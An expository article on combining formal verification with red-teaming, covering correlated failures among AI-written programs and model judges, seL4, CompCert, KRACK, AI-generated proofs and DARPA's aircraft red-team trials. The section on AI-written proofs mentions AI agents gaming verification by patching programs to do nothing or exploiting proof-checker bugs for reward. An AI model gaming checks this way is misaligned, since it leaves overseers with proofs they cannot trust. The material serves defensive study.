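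Diversity (using different people, tools or methods so that layers do not share flaws) still reduced failures in both experiments. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on average on 700 inputs in a million, but groups of three that voted failed on only about 40. In the NASA study, voting reduced the average from about 6,000 in a million to about 200. Voting helped much less in an older UCLA experiment with 18 far less reliable programs. There it reduced the failure rate from 27 to 20 percent on 100 inputs that may have been chosen for their difficulty.

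Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the programs in their application did not fail independently. They advised against using N-version programming in life-critical systems if the decision relied on calculations that assumed independent failures. They also noted that only one of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with spending the same money on testing or formal verification.

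### AI agents repeat the experiment

Writing a program several times was expensive, so the method was used mostly in safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that interest has revived because large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made extra versions cheap.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They tested 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. Of those programs, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs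 failed independently.

Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle can be enormous, even though a much smaller one, with the longest side as its diameter, would contain them all. The mistake appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust programs, and in programs written by competing companies' agents. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, and in 81 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

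The agents also ran into an ambiguity that remained in the specification after Knight and Leveson's careful rewriting. It is unclear which of two complementary angles a program should measure, and the choice matters in borderline cases because of rounding.

The table compares the three experiments. The last column is calculated from the published failure rates of the individual programs.

| Average failures per million inputs | One program | Three programs voting | Three voting, if independent |
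|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 student programs | 700 | 40 | 1 |
| NASA study, 20 programs | 6,000 | 200 | About 100 or fewer |
| Ron and colleagues, 48 AI-written programs | 387 | 131 | 0.3 |

The AI-written programs were more reliable than the students' programs individually, but less reliable in groups of three. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different random inputs and reference programs. Still, it shows that using more reliable programs does not necessarily make their combined vote more reliable.

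Ron and colleagues consider the threefold improvement from voting strong evidence that the method is useful. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures in a million, not far above the 131 for groups of three. A longer entry test would probably have caught the bad program for less money.

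*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also found strong overlap in failures, this time across 224 problems based on programming contests instead of a single specification. The study used twelve models and five programming languages, and first discarded programs that failed basic tests. Voting among five of the remaining programs raised the chance of solving a problem completely from 88 to 91 percent, which is 44 percent of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

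Varying the programming language helped a little, and telling the models to be unconventional hardly helped. No combination beat the best single model. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models. They inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the arrangement of the grid's contents mattered.

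### Different models, same wrong answers

Language models share errors outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

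The greater overlap in errors among accurate models is worrying because those are the models a builder would want to combine. But mistakes in the answer key could inflate that overlap, since the test would record a shared error when accurate models agree on the right answer. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models.

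Majority voting does not correct errors that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

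Shared errors also weaken any arrangement in which one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two AI judges overlapped heavily in what they missed, while the misses of a fixed rule set and an AI judge were nearly independent. This is consistent with Littlewood and Miller's argument for mixing methods.

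### One model in several roles

An AI model can now write a program, its specification and the proof that connects them, and then attack the result. This makes combining proofs with red-teaming much less work, but it also creates a new common cause of failure, because every step depends on the same model's interpretation of what people want.

Suppose a drug pump must not give a patient more than 10 milligrams a day. The doctors mean any 24-hour period, but the model interprets "a day" as a calendar day. Its program therefore allows 10 milligrams at 11 p.m. and another 10 at 1 a.m., which is double the intended limit. Its specification contains the same rule, so the proof is valid. The model's red-team attack also fails to expose the error, because it only tries to get more than 10 milligrams out of the pump between one midnight and the next.

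The proof checker is the only part of this arrangement that does not depend on the model's judgment. It rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but it doesn't check whether the specification is the right one.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this weak point in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026). They gave language models a plain-language requirement and a C program, and asked for a formal specification. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 did not meet their requirements. Verification against a faithful specification should fail for these programs, but some passed.

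Incorrect programs passed their formal specifications in two ways. Some specifications were too weak to expose the bug, and others copied it. Suppose that a program meant to return the larger of two numbers always returns the first. It would satisfy a weak specification that requires only that the result equal one of the inputs. It would also satisfy a specification that copies the bug by requiring the result to equal the first input. More elaborate prompting did not eliminate the problem, and the formal specifications distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones less well than a method in which a model reasoned about the code in ordinary language.

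*Re:Form* (2025), a study of a small model trained to write verified programs, also found weak specifications. Of 115 failures it analyzed, 60 involved a specification weaker than the correct one, and these programs often passed verification.

The same thing happens with tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by language models and had five models write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14 percent of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone caught 25 percent. The same models wrote both sets, so the difference came from what they had already seen. Asking them to reason step by step did not remove the difference. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that saw buggy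 code wrote more tests that treated the bug as correct behavior, and only about 3 percent of their tests exposed it.

A fresh start helps even without a change of model. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tested this on three small services, using 46 faults planted in correct versions. The builder's own tests caught 85 percent of the faults. A second copy of the same model, with no access to the builder's conversation, caught 95 percent. A model from another company, also starting fresh, caught 85 percent.

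This is weak evidence against using different models. Sion and April tried only one pair, and the second company's model may have been worse at the job. More importantly, the planted faults were small edits and the builder's own programs all worked, so the experiment measured how thoroughly each model tested and could not reveal a misunderstanding shared by two copies of one model. Nogueira and colleagues measured mistakes that models made on their own, and found that mixing models helped.

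When the fresh copy worked from the specification before seeing any code, it also often asked about ambiguities that Sion and April had left in on purpose. The builder never raised them when checking its own work. Such a question could have saved the patient with the drug pump, if someone who knew the answer had been there to receive it. For a critical system, it is probably safest to have people who understand the application approve the specification, and to give the red team the original requirement without the builder's interpretation.

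### From the laboratory to a deployed system

Experiments can refute independence much more easily than they can confirm it. A million tests were enough to expose the shared faults in the anti-missile programs. But a program that passes a million random tests could still fail up to about three times in a million, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. US aviation rules are generally taken to allow critical systems no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation or events such as landings. The AI-written programs with perfect records could therefore still share a fault that causes failures far too often for an aircraft, and, as Butler and Finelli argued, experiments cannot show that failures are as rare as the rules require.

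The measured gains also vary too much to predict the gain on a different task. On the same specification, voting among three programs reduced failures by a factor of about 17 when Knight and Leveson's students wrote the programs and about 3 when AI agents did. The experiments do give good reason to reject a safety argument that multiplies the failure rates of similar programs without evidence that the programs fail independently.

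A deployed system also has common causes of failure that these experiments leave out. The anti-missile programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and Knight and Leveson point out that many faults in large systems occur in the connections between components. The versions may also share a computer, an administrator or a voter. Sion and April discovered such a common cause by accident, when a defect in their testing software made 282 tests fail on every program, correct or not. Knight and Leveson also cite a report that about half of the European systems in practical use with separately written programs had shared faults.

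Tests on random inputs reveal little about how programs would fare against an attacker, who chooses his own inputs. None of these experiments paired a formal proof with a red team. They measured how often similar programs or models fail together, so they cannot show how many of the flaws that a proof misses would also be missed by a skilled attacker.

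## What testers and attackers found in formally proved software

Several teams have searched for bugs in software already proved correct. Their results are more directly relevant to combining methods than the experiments on separately written programs, because the proofs and bug searches covered the same code. Where each flaw lies matters more than how many there are. A flaw can lie in the specification, in the proof's model of the software's surroundings (such as the processor or the network), in code that nobody proved, in the proof tools, or in the proved part itself. A flaw in the proved part would be the most alarming, because it would mean that the proof checker had accepted a false proof.

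### What seL4's proof covers

In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification prescribes. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification states what each operation does and leaves open how. For example, it lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run.
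2. The executable specification, which comes from a prototype in the language Haskell, adds data structures and algorithms. Its scheduler goes through the waiting programs in order of priority.
3. The C code, about 8,700 lines, adds the exact layout of data in memory and the shortcuts that make the kernel fast.

The proof shows that each description refines the one above it, which means that the upper description allows everything the lower one can do. If the upper description allows picking any ready program, for example, the lower one may always pick the ready program with the highest priority, but it may never pick a program that isn't ready. Let R(a, c) mean that the lower state c correctly represents the upper state a. The proof must show that whenever R(a, c) holds and the lower system can step from c to c′, the upper system can step from a to some a′ such that R(a′, c′) holds. Then,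 if the two systems start in related states, every state the lower system reaches represents one the upper system could reach, however long they run.

The compiler that translates the C code could still introduce bugs. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, removed the compiler from the trusted computing base. They used a formal model of the ARM processor to turn the machine code into mathematical functions, turned the C code into functions as well, and used automated solvers to show that the two sets match. Other proofs build on this chain to show that a program cannot read or change data without a capability for it, provided the system's builder has handed out capabilities sensibly.

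Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-QED* that building seL4 took about two person-years and verifying it took about twenty. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began, and the proof work found another 144. Most were slips such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification. The comparison favors proof because nobody had tested the kernel very hard at that point.

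The 2009 proof assumed that the processor, including its caches and its tables for translating memory addresses, behaves as its model does. It also assumed the correctness of about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code, which sets up the kernel when the machine starts. The refinement argument requires the two systems to start in related states, so if the boot code fills in a memory table wrongly, the theorem is still true but does not apply to the machine. Devices that write directly to memory, such as some network cards, can also bypass the kernel, so a builder has to exclude them, trust them or restrict them with extra hardware.

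### Timing, which the model left out

The proof that seL4 keeps data confidential covers what programs can read from memory and registers. Its model has no clock, so the proof cannot cover what a program might learn by measuring time.

Suppose two programs take turns on a processor and have no permission to communicate. The first fills the cache, a small and fast memory inside the processor, with its own data. When the second program runs, it replaces some of that data, and the memory addresses it uses determine which data it replaces. If one of those addresses depends on a digit of a secret key, the first program can later infer the digit by checking which of its data has become slow to fetch. The first program never reads the second program's memory, so the attack violates no property that the theorem covers.

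seL4's developers had stated this exclusion openly, and some of them went on to measure the leaks. Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *The Last Mile*, found timing channels on a range of processors running seL4 and tested ways to close them. The Meltdown attack of 2018 was worse because it broke an assumption that the model did make. On many Intel processors, a program could use a timing trick to read kernel memory that the hardware was supposed to protect. seL4's developers responded much as Linux's did, by hiding most of the kernel's memory from the processor while ordinary programs run.

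In *Time Protection* (2019), Ge, Yarom and colleagues extended seL4 to limit such leaks. Their kernel clears the processor core's hidden state whenever it switches between programs that must stay separate, and gives each program its own part of the larger shared cache. It also makes every switch take the same amount of time, because the time needed for clearing could also leak information.

Software alone cannot close timing channels if the processor has no way to clear all of its hidden state. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2021) added one clearing instruction to an open RISC-V processor, which closed all five timing channels they evaluated. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), Buckley, Sison and colleagues worked out how to connect time protection to seL4's existing confidentiality proofs. They assume that the kernel can either clear or divide up each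 piece of hardware state that affects timing, so they don't have to model every cache in detail. A commercial chip's manufacturer, or someone attacking the chip, would have to establish whether it meets that assumption.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug, so the team didn't need to know the correct output in advance.

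In three years, the testers reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

At first, testers found wrong-code bugs in CompCert too. These were in a part of the front end, which reads the C source, that had no proof at the time. In two other cases, CompCert reserved so much memory for a function that the size did not fit in the 16 bits that the PowerPC processor's instruction allows. The proof did not rule this out because its model of the processor omitted the limit. The assembler, a separate program that turns the compiler's output into machine code, rejected the bad instruction.

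After CompCert's developers fixed the front end, the team tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it generated wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested with that result. Many of the other compilers' bugs were in the optimizer, which is the part of CompCert that the proof covers.

The Csmith results are the best evidence that a proof removes bugs from a real program, because Csmith tested every compiler the same way, with the ordinary compilers as a comparison. But CompCert attempts fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer chances to go wrong, and Csmith's random programs are a poor substitute for an attacker who studies the compiler.

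### Three verified distributed systems

Distributed systems give testers more places to look for bugs, because they depend on networks, disks and other computers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines. Their developers had proved the central protocols correct.

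The team found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects a proved core to the operating system and the network. For instance, one system mishandled an error from the operating system and lost data. Three bugs were in specifications, including one that didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The last two were in the verification tools, where a prover crash could look like a successful check.

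Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit for testing the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. This is encouraging for combining proofs with testing, but it doesn't show how often testing catches what a proof overlooks, because the team designed the toolkit after finding the bugs and nobody knows how many more their search missed.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program, and finding a buffer overflow (a write past the end of the memory set aside for some data). The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs rely on, and the proof did not cover the runtime.

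### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. Twelve years later, Vanhoef and Piessens broke the encryption of Wi-Fi traffic anyway, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017). Their attack, known as KRACK, works as follows:

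1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key, sends the fourth message and begins to encrypt data. It numbers its packets from the start.
2. An attacker between the phone and the access point blocks the fourth message.
3. The access point assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again, as the Wi-Fi standard requires.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter, so it encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used.

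The reset is harmful because it makes the phone reuse a keystream, the string of digits it combines with a message to encrypt it. The key and the packet number together determine the keystream. If the keystream is 1010, the phone flips the digits of each message wherever the keystream has a one, so 1100 becomes 0110 and 0011 becomes 1001. An attacker who compares the two encrypted messages sees that they differ in all four places, so the originals must too. If he knows the first was 1100, he can work out that the second was 0011 without learning the key.

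KRACK does not contradict the 2005 proof, because the key stays secret and the attacker impersonates nobody. The proof did not require each key to be installed only once. Vanhoef got the idea for the attack while reading an implementation, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs a key ran twice. In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger published a proof for the repaired protocol, using a model that includes key installation and repeated messages.

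### Where the flaws were

| Location | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Specification | No rule in the Wi-Fi proof against installing a key twice; three of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found |
| Model of the surroundings | No clock in the seL4 model; Intel processors that did not protect kernel memory; no limit on the size of a number in CompCert's PowerPC model |
| Unproved code | CompCert's early front end; eleven of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found; the overflow in Lean's runtime |
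| Proof tools | Two of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found |
| Proved part | None |

The empty last row is evidence only that the proof checkers worked in these cases, since nothing but a checker error would have been counted there. The counts in the other rows partly reflect where people searched, because Fonseca and colleagues looked especially hard at the boundaries of the proofs.

These results fit the argument for combining proofs with attacks. The searches found flaws in things the proofs had assumed, and the tests of CompCert found almost nothing where the proof applied. So a red team, such as the one that attacked aircraft running seL4, should probably spend its time on boot code, device drivers and missing requirements rather than on the proved C code.

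### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most projects. At seL4's rate, an expert verifies about 435 lines of C a year. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected language models to make proofs practical for more projects, because a model can keep generating proofs until the proof checker accepts one.

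The prediction came true within a year. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specializes in formal methods. They chose libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, because each already had at least one fuzz harness, a short program that feeds random inputs to the library. Lim and colleagues describe the method:

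1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors, with extra checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes.
2. Software joins this program to formal models of RISC-V and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes a specification by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in the proof language Rocq, and Rocq's small checking program, its kernel, accepts or rejects it.
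4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version.

An AI agent could cheat in the last step by patching the program to do nothing, since it would then never crash. The developers therefore penalize patches, give credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and log all patches for auditing.

The method covered 239 harnesses. Each proof applies to every input smaller than 64 megabytes, on a RISC-V machine that runs the program as a single thread. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, or roughly 600,000 for a typical program. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Anthropic also released specifications for some programs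 it had not managed to prove.

Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. This is unusually close to a direct comparison of proof and fuzzing, because both used the same harnesses and looked for the same failures. But fuzzing had been removing bugs from these libraries for years, so the count shows only what fuzzing missed, not what a proof might miss.

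The processor is a more practical limitation, since most laptops and servers use x86 chips rather than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof of a complete Linux program on x86. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, but Leip's team, at a security firm, wants to make the method reusable for other programs.

A proof that a harness never crashes can also be valid while the library it calls remains dangerous. Lim and colleagues demonstrated this with a small library that lets a program open a stream of data, read it in pieces and close it. The library should limit each read to the data that remains, but it limits each read to the size of the whole stream. With a 64-byte stream, a first read of 40 bytes is fine, but a second read of 40 bytes runs to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once before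 closing the stream, so the theorem that it never crashes is true for every input, but ordinary use of the library could still trigger the bug.

Google DeepMind attempted something closer to a full security proof in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which verified central parts of libsignal, the library behind the messaging app Signal. An AI agent working with human experts wrote specifications in Lean, and other agents then proved that the machine code satisfies them. The proved properties include forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys cannot decrypt yesterday's messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft).

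The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof. To rely on these proofs, people have to trust the specifications and the model of the Arm processor, which total about 26,000 lines. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that human experts reviewed every specification and that the agents flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for a second look. The project took four weeks.

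EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covers a small program built from libsignal for conversations between two people, not the whole library. The proof does apply to the code that runs, which is an advance on proofs about a protocol's design. KRACK had shown how much can go wrong when a phone implements a handshake's design.

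DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in Signal. This is not very surprising, because Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, had already found problems in the design of one of its handshakes and worked with Signal's developers to improve it. To check that the method could detect a flaw, the DeepMind team put long-fixed vulnerabilities back into the code (two, according to *AlphaProof Code*, a German news article by Schock, 2026). In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure, so the specifications are strong enough to exclude those two flaws. However, the test was small, and the team knew about both flaws beforehand.

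### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

Many people who work on verification now think that the main difficulty has moved from proving theorems to choosing the right ones to prove. Lim and colleagues describe this shift, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports a similar change in the questions people ask. If they are right, the specification becomes the most important thing for a red team to attack as proofs become easier to produce.

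AI models write unreliable specifications, as the study by Wang and colleagues also found. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects further evidence. In one benchmark, models wrote descriptions of real distributed systems that scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on agreement with the code. When asked to describe a system called Etcd, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known paper on the protocol that Etcd uses. In another study, 89.5 percent of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5 percent meant the same as the originals. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in specifications remaining a job for experts, but the figures come from other people's research.

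A valid proof can be worthless if its assumptions can never all be true. In one example, a research team gave an AI model the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45), and asked for a formal version. The model added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so any conclusion follows logically from the assumptions, and the checker would accept a proof that the answer is 51. Software specifications can go wrong in the same way, for example by assuming something about the input that no real input satisfies. One simple precaution is to require at least one example that meets all the assumptions.

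The no-crash theorems avoid this problem because nobody needs to know the purpose of an XML library to want it not to crash. But many serious flaws cause no crash. An online bank could show each customer's balance to every other customer without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such bugs as conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and reports that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can exclude them only after someone has written those rules down.

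Some software already has a written specification. Apple proved that its implementations of two cryptographic algorithms designed to resist quantum computers follow the US government standards FIPS 203 and FIPS 204. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the public document that defines its format. Programs everywhere rely on cryptography, compression and file formats, and many of these have a standard. For software with a standard, the main obstacle was the effort of producing proofs, and it largely disappears when proofs take less effort.

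DeepMind's work on Signal lies somewhere in between. Cryptographers had already defined properties such as forward secrecy, and 26,000 trusted lines is very few compared with 6.5 million. But it is still about three times the length of seL4's C code. That is a lot for people to read with the necessary care, and a mistake in those lines could make the proof meaningless.

Python has no precise written definition, so in practice its meaning is whatever CPython, the standard program for running it, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against real Python before proving anything about it. By November 2026, the work had covered about 16 percent of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Writing a specification can therefore be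 worthwhile for the bugs it exposes before anyone relies on the proof. But a specification copied from code can also copy the code's mistakes, as some did in the study by Wang and colleagues.

There is also good evidence that proving remains difficult. Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz harnesses with ones that make every legal sequence of calls to a library, which would have exposed the bug in their example. They built such harnesses for 29 libraries and released them as open challenges, because proofs about arbitrarily long sequences of calls are much harder than proofs about one fixed sequence. Their project suggests that proving becomes difficult again when specifications improve.

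Other obstacles have little to do with specifications. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor lists missing tools, high costs, and the possibility that nobody adopts the verified code. Many older programming languages, such as COBOL, may lack the formal definition that a proof needs. The Claude proofs don't cover multithreading, libraries loaded at run time, or faulty hardware. Judging by an OpenNET headline, seL4's security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors were finished only around 2026, even though experts have worked on seL4 for over fifteen years.

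The older bug hunts also found weak points outside the specifications. Fonseca and colleagues found eleven bugs in unproved code and only three in specifications. If proofs become easier to produce, they could cover the connecting code, as whole-program proofs already do for small programs. Mistakes in the specification and in the models of the hardware and operating system would then make up more of the remaining bugs.

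The proof checker also becomes more important. An expert who spends years on a proof understands roughly why the theorem is true, and might notice if the checker accepted something absurd, but nobody will read 180 million lines that Claude wrote. An AI system that earns a reward whenever the checker accepts its work will also exploit any error it finds in the checker. A sensible defense is to run every proof through several independently written checkers. Lean (2026) reports that disagreements between such checkers have exposed bugs that neither would have caught alone. But agreement between checkers does not verify the other items on the Ethereum Foundation's list of what has to be trusted in one Lean proof, which include the theorem statements and the tools that translate code into Lean.

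Testing can find some of the errors in a specification. Anthropic's project also produced a program that runs a subset of Python and a proof that the program matches a formal description of the language. A proof could not show that the description fits real Python, so Claude's version and CPython both ran more than 1.7 million random programs, much as Csmith had compared C compilers. According to OpenNET, the results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, leaving roughly 850 disagreements, all in known borderline cases. Random programs do not cover unusual situations very thoroughly. Andrews and Zhang give the example of an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching it, the kind of code an attacker would write on purpose.

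## Red-team trials, from DARPA's aircraft to AI bug searches

Bug hunts in verified programs don't show whether a whole machine built around such programs can withstand an attack. Between 2012 and 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this on real vehicles. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) paid some researchers to rebuild the vehicles' software using proofs and isolated components, and others to try to break in. The work on aircraft alone cost 18 million dollars and took four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

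### Two aircraft, before and after

The aircraft were a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. A red team of professional hackers first attacked the original versions, with six weeks of unrestricted access to the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could take over the quadcopter in flight by commanding it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer. In 2013 they took control of the Little Bird so completely that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*.

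The researchers rebuilt the quadcopter first, rewriting about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language they had designed to rule out memory errors such as buffer overflows. They then proved that the system has no memory errors, that it discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication, and that it eventually acts on every proper message that reaches it. The red team again had all the source code, but after another six weeks it had found no way to hack into the new quadcopter by radio.

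Few owners can afford to rewrite most of their software, so the Little Bird got something more like a renovation. It has a flight computer that keeps it in the air and a mission computer that talks to the ground station and handles the camera. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe how Boeing's engineers changed the mission computer:

1. They moved the old software unchanged into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running on top of the verified kernel seL4.
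2. They split it into several virtual machines with a few narrow connections between them.
3. They replaced the most critical parts, including communications and cryptography, with small programs that run directly on seL4. The camera and Wi-Fi software stayed in a virtual machine running Linux.
4. They assessed the security of the whole from its layout and from the quality of each part.

For the next trial, DARPA gave the red team administrator access to the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack on the camera software had already succeeded. The team could run any code there, but in six weeks they never got out of the partition or disrupted the quadcopter's flight. In one test they attacked the quadcopter from inside while it was flying and completely wrecked the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

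In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a course near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never touched the controls.

### What the proofs did and what the partitions did

seL4's proof guarantees the walls between partitions, but the designers have to decide where the walls go.

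In step 1 of the renovation, the verified kernel was already running, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues note that putting the old software in a virtual machine adds no security by itself. An attacker who broke into the camera software could still have reached everything else, because it was all in the same partition.

Most of the protection came from the system's layout, which applied the principle of least authority to the whole aircraft. On the quadcopter, the Linux partition could pass messages only to a component that handled cryptography, and that component was the only route to the flight computer. It forwarded a command only if the ground station had properly authenticated it. The camera software therefore could not send a flight command, even if an attacker fully controlled it.

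The same layout might have failed on an ordinary kernel. The red team had administrator access for six weeks, and one exploitable kernel bug could have let them bypass the partitions.

Much of the remaining software had weaker evidence behind it or none. The table also draws on *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018).

| Part of the Little Bird | Evidence that it was sound | What would contain a failure |
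|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Machine-checked proof | Nothing, since every partition relied on it |
| Communication and mission software | Ivory's protection against memory errors, without a full proof of correct behavior | The partitions |
| Network software | Careful engineering in ordinary C | Encryption, which exposes tampered messages |
| Camera software on Linux | None; the designers expected it to have vulnerabilities | The partitions, and checks on the data it sent |
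| Flight computer's operating system | A commercial product without a proof | The mission computer, which stood between it and the outside world |

The tool that assembled the finished system was also mostly unverified. In *Hints for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical System Design*, Pike (2016), whose team built the quadcopter's autopilot, compares wrapping a large, complex build system around verified software to "putting a skyscraper on quicksand".

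The published accounts don't describe any attack on the same partitions running on an unproved kernel, so the trial can't show how much the proof added. It also tested only one kind of decentralized design, in which authority is divided among components. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorized user may order anything, including a crash, and saw no straightforward remedy if an attacker stole that user's identity. One remedy would be to require two operators to approve dangerous commands, but operators of a military aircraft may not have time for that.

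### The red team's own account

DARPA says that nobody has hacked the system "to this day" and that a challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON also failed. However, the red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *THE FRACTURE PROJECT* (2017), credits the builders with unprecedented security against many important classes of attack but adds that "vulnerabilities in these systems remained at the end of the program". The team had found many others earlier, which the builders fixed between rounds.

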